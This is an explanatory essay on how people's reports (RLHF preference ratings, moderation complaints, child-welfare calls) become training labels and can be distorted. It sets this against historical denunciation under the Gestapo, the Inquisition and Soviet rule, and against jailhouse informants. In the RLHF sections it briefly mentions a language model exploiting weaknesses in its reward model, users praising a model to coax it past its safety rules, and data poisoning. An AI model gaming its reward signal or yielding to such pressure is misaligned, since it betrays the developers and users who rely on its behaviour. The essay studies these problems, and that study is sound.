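# Reliability and manipulation of human reports used to train AI systems

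## How does a person's report become something a machine learns from?

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Each example usually carries a label, the answer that the model learns to reproduce, such as "spam" for an email or "tumour" for a scan. Often no instrument can supply the label, so developers get it from people. A company asks people which of two chatbot answers is better. A social network invites users to report posts that break its rules, and a public agency takes calls about families its staff have never met.

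All of these are reports. A person (the reporter) makes a statement about someone or something, and an authority, company or training process (the receiver) collects it and acts on it as evidence. Authorities relied on reports long before anyone trained a model. They acted on denunciations (unsolicited reports of another person's alleged wrongdoing) and on the word of informers, whom they recruited, paid or pressed to report on others. Their files show how private motives can distort information. With machine learning, a report can now also affect cases the reporter has never heard of, because the model applies what it learned from one example to others that resemble it.

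### A choice between two answers

A chatbot begins as a language model that learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers then train it further on example answers written by people. But qualities such as tact and safety are hard to capture in a single correct answer, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such comparisons to train the model.

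One example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of outputs from many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The rater, the person who judges the outputs, preferred GPT-4's answer. For training, this becomes a record with three parts: the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The record doesn't show whether the rater cared about the correct name, the greater length or the careful tone.

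Developers use many thousands of these records to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and produces a number, the reward. No one ever gives the reward model a correct number to copy. Its developers fit the numbers to the comparisons with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same question, then

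P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, e^−1 is about 0.37, and the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give 73% again, because only the difference enters the formula.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices that raters reported as probable as possible. When the formula gives A a 73% chance, a report in favour of A slightly widens the gap between the rewards. A report in favour of B narrows the gap by 2.7 times as much, because the formula gave that choice a lower probability. Over many comparisons of the same pair, these changes balance when the formula's percentage matches the share of raters who chose A.

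Next, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its earlier version. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of giving better answers. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists other AI systems and automatic checkers as sources of comparisons alongside human raters. The same text describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. When the comparisons come from people, the reward model is a proxy for what those people reported.

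### A complaint about a post

On a social network, the report is a complaint. ROOST's *Reports*, a page of documentation for the moderation tool Coop, lists the reporter's identity, the content, the reason for the complaint and sometimes the surrounding messages or the author's recent activity as parts of a report. Coop turns the complaint into a job and sends it to a queue, where a moderator acts on it.

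Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses both software and people to review posts. If the software can analyse a post, it automatically acts on it or leaves it alone. Reviewers handle the other cases, prioritising posts that could lead to harm offline and rule-breaking posts that are spreading fast. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, a reviewer's decision both settles the case and trains the software to find similar posts. A new classifier, a model that sorts posts by whether they break a rule, may start with low confidence. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes it as becoming more accurate after thousands of human decisions.

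The reviewer supplies the label in this chain, so a false complaint does not automatically become a false label. But complaints help determine which posts reviewers look at, and a post that nobody reviews gets no human label. Reviewing the wrong posts also wastes reviewers' time, even when every verdict is correct. Meta found that under an earlier way of ordering the queue, reviewers spent too much time on minor or clearly harmless content, and many of their decisions did little to improve the software. A platform that treated the complaints themselves as labels would give complainants much more direct influence over the classifier.

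### A call about a child

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report that a child may be neglected, a call screener checks the names against county records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. This statistical model, which the county introduced in 2016, produces a score from 1 to 20 based on the estimated chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the default is to investigate if the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, and not to investigate if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

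Calls are inputs to this model. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) lists the variables in the model's second version, which include the number of calls about the child in the past 90, 365 and 548 days and whether the alleged perpetrator had appeared in earlier calls. A call that led to no further action can therefore still change the score for the next call.

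In the tool's first version, a call could also be the outcome the model learned to predict. One of its two component models estimated whether a child whose case the county had declined to investigate would be the subject of another call within two years. The county dropped that component in 2018. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that high scores could reflect custody disputes or other situations in which people call repeatedly about the same issue. The component also tended to overrepresent Black children, because calls were the most racially disproportionate step in the process.

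A judge's order to remove a child from home is a better outcome to predict, because several people have examined the family before the judge issues it. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that the order is still a decision by the child-welfare system and doesn't measure harm directly. They therefore compared the scores with hospital records, and found that the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were 1.7 times as high for children in the high-risk group as for the rest.

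### How reports go wrong

Raters sometimes make honest errors, such as misreading a question and picking the worse answer. Others put in too little effort to form an opinion, like a rater who clicks the left-hand answer forty times in a row to finish sooner. Some of these mistakes are random label error, which does not depend on who or what the label describes. Others are biased, meaning that they lean in one direction, and even a sincere rater can make them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a rater may prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in an answer that is wrong.

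Strategic misreporting differs from confusion or bias because the reporter deliberately states something they don't believe, or exaggerates what they do believe, to bring about an outcome. More time and clearer instructions may help a confused or biased rater, but they won't stop a strategic one, who already understands the task.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model this mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that each rater has a personal set of rewards. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with those rewards, so they sometimes pick the answer they like less. A strategic rater answers as if they had a different set of rewards, chosen so that the resulting language model will suit them better. Researchers who study poisoning, the deliberate addition of false or misleading examples to training data, usually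 assume instead that an attacker corrupts some fraction of the data, and ask how much damage the training method can withstand.

A single label doesn't show whether the rater was honest, and totals may not help much. Suppose 100 raters answer honestly and 73 prefer answer A to answer B. The fitted reward for A is about 1 higher than the reward for B. If ten of the 73 choose B instead, the count becomes 63 to 37 and the gap falls to about 0.53, whether those ten lied or sincerely changed their minds.

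Much of what ordinary users tell a chatbot doesn't fit neatly into these categories because it was never meant as a report. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studies the praise and complaints that people type during conversations, which developers can collect and use for training. In one of its two datasets, many of the requests that drew praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. These users may have sincerely liked the answers, but a developer who treats "great job" as a sign of quality will still learn the wrong lesson from it.

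### Accusations, ratings and spite

A call alleging neglect makes a claim about events in a house. The claim is true or false regardless of what the caller feels, the caller may be the only witness, and a family suffers if the claim is wrong. A rating mostly expresses the rater's own judgment. Some ratings concern facts, as with the two answers about South Africa's president, but a rating that favours a warmer tone is false only if it misreports what the rater thinks. Ratings are also easier to repeat, because a developer can show the same two answers to ten more people, while no one can go back and observe what a caller described. A complaint about a post shares features with both. Reviewers can read the post themselves, but its author may lose an account, and the complainant may know and dislike the author.

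An accusation made out of dislike can still be true, as when a tenant takes revenge on a landlord by reporting wiring that really is dangerous. Pei and Strulovici (2020) allow for this in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, a mathematical model of when witnesses accuse. Their witness weighs a wish to see offenders punished, the risk of retaliation if the accusation fails, and a private grudge or affinity unrelated to whether the offence took place. With one potential witness, the result depends on the strength of the grudge. Someone well disposed to the suspect stays silent even about a real offence. Someone with a moderate grudge makes an accusation only if the offence happened. Someone with a strong enough grudge makes it either way, so the accusation carries no information even when it is true.

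### When a report is informative

The receiver usually cannot see whether a reporter holds a grudge, and so has to reason about reporters as a group. Pei and Strulovici measure how informative an accusation is by dividing the chance of a report if the accused is guilty by the chance of a report if the accused is innocent. If this ratio is 1, the receiver learns nothing from the report.

The probability that a reported person is guilty depends on both the ratio and the base rate, which is how common the offence is in the whole group. Suppose that 1 in 100 of 10,000 people is guilty, and that 30% of the guilty and 1% of the innocent are reported, a ratio of 30. The receiver gets 30 reports about the 100 guilty people and 99 about the 9,900 innocent ones, so 30 of the 129 people reported, or 23%, are guilty. Even with a ratio this high, most of the accusations are false because innocent people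 far outnumber guilty ones.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer by multiplying the odds of guilt before the report by the ratio to get the odds after it. Odds of 1 to 99 become 30 to 99. People often leave out the starting odds, a mistake known as the base rate fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) illustrates it with blood from a crime scene that matches a defendant. If 5% of unrelated people would match by coincidence and the starting chance that the blood is the defendant's is 1%, the match raises that chance to about 17%. Someone who ignored the starting chance might wrongly put it at 95%.

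If spite raises the share of innocent people who are reported from 1% to 3%, the receiver gets 297 reports about innocent people instead of 99. It still gets 30 about guilty people, so the guilty share of reports falls to 30 in 327, about 9%. Spite would presumably produce a few more true reports too, but even if the figure for the guilty also rises by two points, to 32%, the share is still just under 10%. A receiver that labeled every reported person "guilty" and trained a model on the result would have given the model wrong labels in 77% of those cases before the rise in spite and in 91% after it. These errors would also be concentrated on people whom somebody dislikes, and errors with a pattern tend to harm a model more than scattered ones.

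A higher base rate makes the same reporters look far more reliable. If 1 person in 10 were guilty, 77% of the accusations would be true at the original reporting rates, and 53% would be true if spite tripled. But the receiver seldom knows the base rate and cannot work it out from the number of reports. Reports would rise from 129 to 327 if spite tripled, but also if spite stayed the same and the number of guilty people grew from 100 to about 780, in which case 72% of the accusations would be true.

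## How often were denunciations false, and why did people make them?

Historians have studied denunciation most closely in Nazi Germany, where people reported neighbours, colleagues and relatives to the Gestapo, the secret police, without being paid or legally required to. Many denouncers had a private quarrel with the person they named. Some of their accusations were false and others accurate, and no one has found a sound way to work out the proportions.

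### A small police force with many helpers

The Gestapo was much smaller than its reputation suggested. In Prussia in 1935 it had one officer for every 25,000 people, according to *Social Penetration and Police Action* (Mallmann, 1997). In industrial Saxony it had one for about every 10,500. By January 1944 it had 31,374 officers, but it was also policing much of occupied Europe.

Private denunciations made up for part of the shortage. Studies of four parts of Germany, cited by Mallmann, found that such reports led to 55 to 80% of charges for several offences that the police could rarely observe. These included listening to foreign radio stations, forbidden contact with foreigners, "race defilement" (the regime's term for sex between Jews and non-Jewish Germans), and criticising the regime, which the "treachery" law of 1934 made a crime. In 1937 the Gestapo received reports about 17,168 people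 under that law alone.

German law did not require anyone to make these reports. Reinhard Heydrich, the head of the security police, planned a "people's information service" with penalties for those who kept quiet, but the regime abandoned it in 1939 because it might damage national solidarity. Mallmann gives the example of the caretaker at Munich University who reported members of the White Rose, a student resistance group, for throwing leaflets into a hall. Nobody would have punished him for saying he hadn't recognised them. The Gestapo publicly complained about anonymous letters, knowing that people used them to vent private grievances, though it did not simply throw them away. Denunciations peaked in 1943 and 1944, after the war had turned against Germany.

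Volunteers were less useful against organised resistance, because underground groups hid their work from the neighbours. The Gestapo therefore pursued these groups mainly through informers. It also had help beyond its own staff, since every government office and party organisation had to pass on any sign of opposition it noticed (Dörner 2001, *NS-Herrschaft und Denunziation*).

### Counting the reports

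The share of cases found to have begun with a denunciation depends heavily on which files a historian studies. In the 1970s Reinhard Mann examined 825 cases from the Gestapo's Düsseldorf archive and found that 213, or 26%, began with a report from the public. He left out about half the archive, including the files on Jews and foreign workers. He also took every file from some of the smallest categories but only one in ten from the largest, so 26% is not the average for the whole archive.

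Joshi (2002), in *Women’s Modes of Behaviour in National Socialist Alltag (1933-1945)*, examined the groups that Mann had omitted. She read 465 files: 138 on Jews, 200 on the treachery law, 88 on communists and 39 on foreign workers and minorities. She picked categories where she expected to find denouncers, then looked for more cases in which wives had reported their husbands. Because this was not a random sample of the archive, her percentages describe only the kinds of case she chose.

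Of the 138 files on Jews, 61 (44%) began with a report from a private person. Another 34 began with the Gestapo's own work, such as house searches and opening mail, and 43 had no clear source. Joshi recorded how 52 of the denouncers knew the people they accused. Twenty-eight were neighbours, nine had met them through work or business, and five were relatives. Most of the files on communists began instead with raids, searches and informers.

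The source of a tip is often unclear, because many files open with a phrase such as "as we have come to know", which could refer to a neighbour, an informer or a policeman. The historian Robert Gellately, who studied files on Jews in Würzburg, assumed that such tips came from the public, which is partly why his share was about 57%. Mann had usually credited them to the Gestapo, and Joshi put most of them in a separate group. If all 43 of her unclear cases came from the public, her share would rise from 44% to 75%.

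### Spiteful and true, spiteful and false

Mallmann concludes that most denouncers, as far as anyone can tell, cared less about ideology than about a personal rift or a business rival. One, the wife of a Frankfurt judge, resented two Jewish girls because her husband was friends with them. To stop him from seeing them, she urged the Gestapo to deport both to the east. Neither the Gestapo nor the residents' registration office had previously listed the girls as Jewish. Her information was accurate, and the Gestapo put both on the next transport.

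An untrue report could also do serious harm. In July 1942 three neighbours accused a Jewish woman, whom Joshi calls Frau Müller, of an affair with a non-Jewish man while her husband, a German soldier, was at the front. Her husband had asked the man, a friend, to help the family. The neighbours were suspicious partly because the man had done a repair in the toilet, though the husband was at home that day. The Gestapo found no witness to an affair and called the charge baseless. But while investigating, it found that Frau Müller did not carry the identity card that the law required of Jews. The authorities fined her 80 marks, and the army expelled her husband for being married to her.

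The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas classifies denunciations by motive rather than truth. In Kalyvas (2006), *A Theory of Irregular War I*, part of the book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, a denunciation is political if the main reason for it is loyalty to a cause, and malicious if the main reason is personal. Malicious denunciations are often false, but they can be true. During the Second World War, the Germans burned down the Norwegian village of Telavåg and deported all its men after a woman truthfully told them that British agents were passing through. She informed on the agents because she hadn't received her share of the coffee and other goods they brought.

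### Soviet letters and civil wars

Soviet citizens also wrote to the authorities to denounce one another. The historian Sheila Fitzpatrick, whom Kalyvas quotes, describes denouncers who wanted the state to act against someone they knew, for example by disgracing a professional rival, punishing a former spouse or evicting a neighbour from a crowded communal apartment. Regional officials knew that peasants were using denunciations to pursue village feuds. Another historian, François-Xavier Nérard, sees some denunciations as protest by people who had no other way to complain.

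Civil wars create similar opportunities, because an armed group that doesn't know an area depends on residents to tell it who its enemies are. Kalyvas collected accounts from dozens of wars. In Vietnam, some of the people who identified Vietcong members for the Americans and their allies had private enemies, such as a man who had stolen a sweetheart or a farmer who had never repaid a loan. A Guatemalan officer told villagers to bring him guerrillas, not people they were in a dispute with over land, a cow, a woman or money. In a Greek village, a young man kept telling the rebel committee that a neighbour was speaking against the organisation. The young man loved the neighbour's sister, and the neighbour had come between them. A committee member told Kalyvas that he had ignored the accusation.

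Whole factions also used denunciations against each other. Kalyvas (2003), in *The Ontology of “Political Violence”*, describes how Afghan groups accused their rivals of belonging to the Taliban or al-Qaeda so that American aircraft would bomb them. In the Philippine province of Iloilo, eight prominent men were killed in 1942, during the Japanese occupation. The historian Alfred McCoy traced all eight killings to contests for local office that had begun before the war.

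In another of Kalyvas's cases, from Kosovo just after the war, an Albanian woman accused a Serb of kidnapping her, and American troops arrested him. They then discovered that her family had been trying to force him to sell them his apartment. The army decided, without proof, that the accusation was false.

### Ideology, group hatred and private gain

Some denouncers acted out of ideology. A student who worked for the Vietcong said he had reported his friends because he saw them as the enemy and wanted them dead so that there would be peace. In 1937 an SS officer reported the writer Ricarda Huch for telling him in private that she despised the German people and thought Jews were far better. His motive is uncertain, but he had no obvious quarrel with her.

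Dörner's figures on the treachery law also suggest that politics mattered. People from communist and strongly Catholic circles were overrepresented among the accused, and Nazi Party members were underrepresented. Quarrels between neighbours would not produce that pattern if they were equally likely to involve anyone and equally likely to end in a denunciation. Still, the pattern doesn't prove that the denouncers were committed Nazis. Opponents of the regime probably made more critical remarks, and a person with a grudge may have realised that the police would readily believe an accusation against a communist.

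Conflict between groups helps explain who was vulnerable, but Kalyvas argues that if a conflict were purely between groups, any member of the other side would do as a target. A Barcelona resident told him that during the Spanish Civil War, when class decided who counted as an enemy, concierges in well-to-do buildings often picked particular residents as victims because of personal grudges.

The evidence that people denounced others out of private interest comes mostly from individual stories and the opinions of the police. Weyland (2024), in *“Polenfreundlichkeit” and Pettiness*, examined dozens of Düsseldorf files in which people accused residents of the Ruhr of loyalty to Poland. The Gestapo often attributed these accusations to personal vendettas. Weyland uses the term "petty totalitarianism" for this situation, in which the state had so much control over daily life that people brought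 it their personal conflicts, and officers then had to sort through a lot of unreliable information.

Kalyvas concedes that the evidence on local disputes is anecdotal, because researchers have no systematic measure of them. Police files may also exaggerate the role of private motives. An accused person had good reason to tell the police about an old quarrel with the denouncer, while a denouncer who acted from conviction may have left no evidence of a motive beyond the accusation itself.

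More than one explanation often fits the same report. In late 1940 the local party told the Gestapo that a Jewish woman, whom Joshi calls Frau Schimmel, was abusing her neighbours and speaking against the regime. The Gestapo found that her husband had served an eviction notice on one couple, the Rosenthals, and that Frau Schimmel was suing Frau Rosenthal for defamation. Frau Rosenthal could no longer remember the exact remarks against the regime.

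In 1943, with the deportation of Jews under way, Frau Rosenthal and two other women tried again. In their letter, they complained about liquid manure on a hedge, loud belching and an unfair share of firewood. They also stressed the sacrifices of soldiers' families and referred to Frau Schimmel throughout as "the Jewess". They asked only for a stern warning, but Joshi believes they wanted much more. The Gestapo gave Frau Schimmel a warning and closed the file. The quarrel was private, but the women could hope to win it this way only because the state was persecuting Jews. Their hatred of Jews may well have been sincere too.

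### Did the regime create the denouncers?

Gellately has argued that German society policed itself. Dörner objects that this leaves out the regime's part. People in every society inform on one another, but soon after the Nazis took power in 1933, they made political crimes of jokes and grumbles that people had previously had a basic right to express. The opportunity to report such remarks ended as soon as the regime fell in 1945. The state also made denunciation easy, because its many local offices and party branches all accepted complaints.

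Dörner thinks some historians have too dark a view of the public because they have spent so long with the case files. Nearly every file on certain offences begins with a denunciation, while remarks that nobody reported left no file. The 17,168 people reported under the treachery law in 1937 were about one in 4,000 inhabitants, and Dörner is certain that hundreds of thousands of punishable remarks went unreported. Some listeners kept quiet because they agreed with what they heard. Others feared revenge or being shunned by their neighbours, or hesitated to ruin a whole family. There were still enough denouncers that nobody could feel safe in any group, and the regime did not need most people to join them.

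In *Denunciations and Nazi Germany*, Gellately (1997) distinguishes research on the structures of state and society from research on the experience of ordinary people, and finds that neither is sufficient alone. A law that made a remark punishable doesn't explain why one listener went to the police and another stayed at home. Gellately also wants historians to rethink what they mean by willingness, consent and support under a dictatorship. The judge's wife in Frankfurt was willing to use the Gestapo, but that doesn't mean she supported the government.

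The two historians differ more in emphasis than on the facts. Dörner agrees that witnesses had a real choice and considers it essential to judging them. But he is right that the number of denunciations is a poor measure of popular support or of how people actually behaved. Reports can increase because an authority has made more things reportable, even if people talk and behave as before.

The kind of offence also affects who reports it. Women made only 16 to 25% of the reports under the treachery law in the three regions Dörner gives figures for. In Joshi's files on Jews, the named denouncers included 24 women and 29 men, counting women who acted through a man. Dörner had suspected that the files on "race defilement" might show a different balance, so a profile of the typical denouncer based on one offence may be wrong for another.

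### What the files cannot show

An accusation recorded as false in a Gestapo file is usually one that the police did not believe. But the police could be wrong. Weyland points out that people testified under immense duress, so a confession might confirm something that never happened. The police could also reject a true report for lack of witnesses.

The police also judged every case by the regime's own laws. Dörner notes that people who denounced Jews in hiding did not need to allege any offence, because revealing the hidden person's presence was enough. A historian could correctly count these reports as "true", but the total would be a strange measure of how well denunciation worked.

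Many records of denunciations no longer exist. Other denunciations never reached the Gestapo because people took them to the Nazi Party, which forwarded only a few. Even a complete archive would leave out people nobody reported, so a historian could not use it to calculate Pei and Strulovici's ratio, which measures how informative an accusation is.

Denouncers also had good reason to hide their role. During fieldwork in Greece, Kalyvas met several people who admitted to acts of violence in the civil war, but no one who admitted to having denounced anybody. Signatures are not always reliable either. In 1943 a letter to the Nazi Party's regional leader in Düsseldorf accused a shop assistant of having Jewish parents and dealing in smuggled goods. It was signed with the names of two saleswomen from the same firm. The Gestapo found that the accused woman was a non-Jewish orphan raised by an aunt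 who had married a Jew. One of the two saleswomen said she knew nothing about the letter, and the police could not trace the other. Joshi plausibly attributes the letter to professional jealousy, but nobody can be sure who wrote it.

Kalyvas concludes that it is impossible to estimate how many accusations in civil wars were false. One American in Iraq said that out of a hundred tips from Iraqi intelligence, only one had worked out, but the units that received such tips had no way to check most of them properly, so impressions like his can't replace an estimate.

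Peter Hart, whose work Kalyvas summarises, checked the Irish Republican Army's killings of suspected informers between 1916 and 1923 against British police and intelligence records. He found that most of the people the IRA shot as informers had never informed, and that most of the real informers escaped suspicion. This is unusually good evidence of error, because historians can only occasionally compare records from both sides of a conflict. But it tests the IRA's verdicts, so it does not show which mistakes began with a neighbour's false report and which the IRA made by itself.

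## What changes when informers are rewarded or threatened?

Most of the denouncers in the Gestapo's files came forward without pay or orders. Other authorities promised informers money, mercy or release from jail, or made it dangerous not to report. In *Denunciation and Social Control*, Bergemann (2017) compared the two arrangements in Spain around 1500 and in seventeenth-century Russia, and found that people accused different targets under each.

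### Pleasing the authority or harming a rival

Bergemann's coercion model covers any setting where the authority gives people a reason to report. The reason is usually a threat, but he also includes money and promotion, because in each case the reporter is thinking about what the authority wants. In his volunteer model, the authority welcomes reports but neither pays for them nor punishes silence. Reporters then gain only from the harm they do to the person they name, such as a competitor or a disliked neighbour. Real cases can mix the two models.

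If the volunteer model is right, we would expect people to accuse neighbors they know well and who are roughly their social equals. Rivalries require regular contact, and people gain more from ruining someone whose position they could plausibly take. We would also expect volunteers to usually name one person, since most people have few enemies. Someone who wants to satisfy an authority doesn't need to know the accused well, and does better by naming several people, especially those who fit the authority's idea of an offender.

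Bergemann expects many false denunciations both when people are pressured to inform and when they volunteer. People under pressure may know nothing useful, or may want to protect those they could truthfully accuse. A volunteer may want to denounce an enemy but know of no real offence to report. Bergemann's models do not predict which setting will produce more false reports.

### Soria before and after 1500

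The Spanish crown set up its Inquisition to find conversos (Jewish converts to Christianity and their descendants) who still followed Jewish practices in secret. Inquisitors travelled from village to village. Until 1500 they began each visit with an Edict of Grace, which usually gave people 30 days to confess and tell everything they knew about others. Anyone who did so was supposed to escape trial and burning. Conversos had good reason to fear trial, since the tribunal in Valencia convicted 99.4% of the people it tried between 1478 and 1530.

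The Edict of Grace's promise of protection was mostly worthless. In Valencia, 88% of those who cooperated under it later faced trial anyway, because inquisitors could always say that a person had held something back. By 1500 this was widely known, and the inquisitors switched to an Edict of Faith, which still asked for denunciations but offered no protection. Bergemann says the institution's other features stayed the same.

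He used 554 complaints that the inquisitors' notaries recorded between 1486 and 1502 in the diocese of Soria and Burgo de Osma, in north-central Spain. He removed 86 complaints by Jews, who had not been under the same pressure as conversos, which left 171 from before 1500 and 297 from later. All the differences in this table are statistically significant.

| Share of denunciations in which... | Before 1500, with protection for reporters | From 1500, without protection |
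|---|---|---|
| the accused lived in the same village | 48% | 63% |
| accuser and accused had a close relationship | 27% | 51% |
| accuser and accused were of the same sex | 68% | 80% |
| the accuser named more than one person | 23% | 13% |
| the alleged offence was a Jewish practice | 46% | 27% |
| the accused was already dead | 25% | 5% |

When the accuser and the accused lived in different villages, the median distance between them fell from 96 to 30 kilometres. Accusations of Jewish practices, the offence the inquisitors most wanted to hear about, gave way to other complaints. The Inquisition also punished heretical remarks and curses spoken in anger, so someone with a grudge could make many different accusations. Six accusers, all after 1500, admitted to past enmity with the person they named.

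The accusations against the dead fit the theory especially well. Denouncing a dead person didn't help anyone get ahead of a rival, but because the inquisitors put dead people on trial, a frightened villager could show willingness to cooperate by naming one.

Other changes by 1500 could explain part of the fall in both kinds of accusation. In 1492 the crown expelled all Jews who refused to convert, and conversos who lost their Jewish neighbours may really have kept fewer Jewish customs. The inquisitors' early visits may also have brought out decades of old stories, some about people long dead, that nobody needed to repeat later. These changes do less to explain why people started naming closer acquaintances.

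It is also unclear which accusers were conversos, because the records identify Jews but do not separate conversos from other Christians, who had never needed the protection. Bergemann argues from studies of Valencia and Ciudad Real that most accusers probably were conversos, and that if they were not, the pattern should hardly have changed in 1500. A bigger limitation is that the outcomes of the cases are unknown, so the Soria records can show that people told the inquisitors different things but not how much of it was true.

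Pressure on one person can also spread to others. In *Endogenous dynamics of denunciation*, Estévez, Salihović and Sgourev studied an inquisitorial trial of Waldensians, members of a Christian movement that the Church treated as heretical. They analyse denunciation as both a response to growing pressure on a person and a source of further pressure on that person's social contacts. An authority that threatens one villager may therefore receive reports from several, and ten such reports are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

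### Prisoners and free people in Russia

The Russian records do include verdicts. After Mikhail Romanov became tsar in 1613, he extended the duty to report treasonous words and acts, known as the Sovereign's Word and Deed, to all social classes. In practice, people who kept quiet did not fear punishment. Those who reported could expect an interrogation and no reward, and sometimes jail or torture if an official thought they were hiding something.

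Many prisoners believed that useful information would get them out of jail, especially if they could reach someone above the local constable. A person being arrested or beaten could call out that they knew of a Word or Deed, and the officials would stop and open an inquiry.

Bergemann used 453 denunciations that Mark Lapman had collected from a Moscow archive. He excluded those by nobles and three from before Mikhail's reign, which left 234 by free people and 177 by prisoners. The prisoner group included 48 people who were being arrested or beaten at the time. Investigators judged 74% of the prisoners' denunciations to be fabricated, compared with 28% of those by free people.

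The prisoners' reports also differed in content. In 32% of them the prisoner never named a culprit, compared with 7% for free people. A report without a name can't be used to hurt a neighbour, but it might win an audience with a senior official. Among prisoners, 46% demanded to give their evidence to the tsar in person, compared with 6% of free people. Prisoners were also more likely to accuse several people at once (18% compared with 3%).

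These nameless reports explain only part of the difference in fabrication. Even if the investigators counted all of them as false, 62% of the prisoners' other denunciations would still be fabricated, compared with 23% for free people.

Some denouncers who admitted to lying gave a reason. Of the prisoners, 65% said they had wanted something from the authorities, such as release or an end to a beating, and 2% said they had acted out of spite. Among free people, 18% gave each of these reasons. Confessed liars are unreliable about their own motives, and many pleaded drunkenness or insanity instead. But both groups had reason to choose a forgivable excuse, so the difference between their answers is still informative.

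Prisoners may have been more dishonest than other people to begin with. Bergemann accepts that this could help explain the 74%, and he doesn't use the figure to argue that incentives produce more lies. He replies that a criminal character doesn't clearly explain the other patterns, such as naming more people or people from further away. He adds that people may have been jailed for reasons that had little to do with their character.

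The reply is fairly convincing about the demand to see the tsar, since anyone who wanted to leave prison had reason to make it, honest or not. It doesn't settle how much a reward increases lying. Investigators may also have been quicker to disbelieve a prisoner, which would raise the figure even if both groups lied equally often. If most accusers in both periods were conversos, the comparison in Soria largely avoids the problem of character, but it includes no verdicts.

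### Paying for a confession

Bergemann sees a modern version of the coercion model in plea bargains, in which defendants give evidence against others in return for shorter sentences. American prosecutors also use jailhouse informants, prisoners who testify about what another prisoner supposedly told them. Researchers can test the effect of such rewards directly in experiments, where they know whether the other person confessed.

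*Law, Research, and Recommendations Regarding Jailhouse Informant Witnesses* (Mecikalski, Street and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Christopher Robertson and Alex Winkelman. Participants imagined that they were in prison and that detectives had asked them about a fellow inmate. Some learned that the inmate had confessed to them, and others that he had not. The researchers then offered everyone up to four rewards in turn, from a reduced penalty to full immunity with financial support. Of those told that the inmate had confessed, 94% were willing to testify. Among the others, 7% were willing to testify falsely for the smallest reward, rising to 20% by the largest.

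If 94% of people who heard a confession would testify to it whatever the reward, then at the smallest reward they were about 13 times as likely to testify as people who heard none. At the largest reward, they were less than 5 times as likely. If one inmate in ten really confesses to a cellmate, 60% of the offers to testify would be true at the smallest reward, and only 34% at the largest.

A detective who keeps asking different prisoners will probably find a false witness, even if most prisoners are honest. If ten cellmates each have a 7% chance of agreeing to lie, independently of one another, the chance that at least one will do so is 52%. If they each have a 20% chance, it is 89%.

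The participants only imagined being prisoners and had nothing at stake, so the percentages are unlikely to carry over to a real jail. They also heard the offers in succession, and some may have given in because the detectives kept asking. But the experiment shows the same people becoming more willing to lie as the offers improved, which Bergemann's Russian data could not show.

A reward can also prompt people to make true reports they would otherwise withhold. Mecikalski and colleagues discuss a set of real trials in which 38% of informants said they had hesitated to come forward because they feared for their safety. In the experiment, almost everyone who had heard a confession was willing to report it, so a reward could add few true reports.

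### Informants in wrongful convictions

*Sometimes the Snitch Recants* (Heath, Stein and colleagues, 2023) used case summaries from three databases to examine the first 375 people in the United States cleared by DNA evidence. Jailhouse informants played a part in 55 of the cases, or 15%. There was evidence of a deal in 28 of those 55, and the databases gave no reason for the testimony in another 26, so the true number of deals may be higher. The informant's testimony was the only main evidence in seven cases, and informants later recanted in 13.

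The share differs in other collections of cases. Wrongful Convictions Blog's *New Research Elevates Concerns over Snitch Testimony* (2015) reports a count by the National Registry of Exonerations, which also includes people cleared without DNA. Informants contributed to 119 of 1,567 convictions, or 8%, but to 15% of those for murder and 23% of those that led to a death sentence. Mecikalski and colleagues link a much higher share, about 45% of 111 death-row exonerations, to jailhouse informants, but Heath and colleagues explain that this figure includes other kinds of informant.

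These percentages don't measure how often jailhouse informants lie, because the samples were drawn from cases with innocent defendants. Nearly every informant in those cases was bound to be wrong, and the samples omit informants who accurately reported a guilty person's confession.

Trial transcripts are better evidence of what false informants say. The psychologist Jeffrey Neuschatz and colleagues, whose results Mecikalski and colleagues summarise, analysed testimony from 43 jailhouse informants in the rape trials of men whom DNA later cleared. Of the 33 informants who testified for the prosecution, 94% reported a confession. They usually gave details, between four and five on average, and about two-thirds of each informant's details were accurate. Only 14% of the testimonies with accurate details included anything the public could not have known.

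Prosecutors want confessions in roughly the way inquisitors wanted reports of Jewish practices. This pattern fits the coercion model, but prosecutors also chose the witnesses. A prisoner who offered nothing useful would not have reached the courtroom, so the 94% reflects the prosecutors' selection as well as the informants' inventions.

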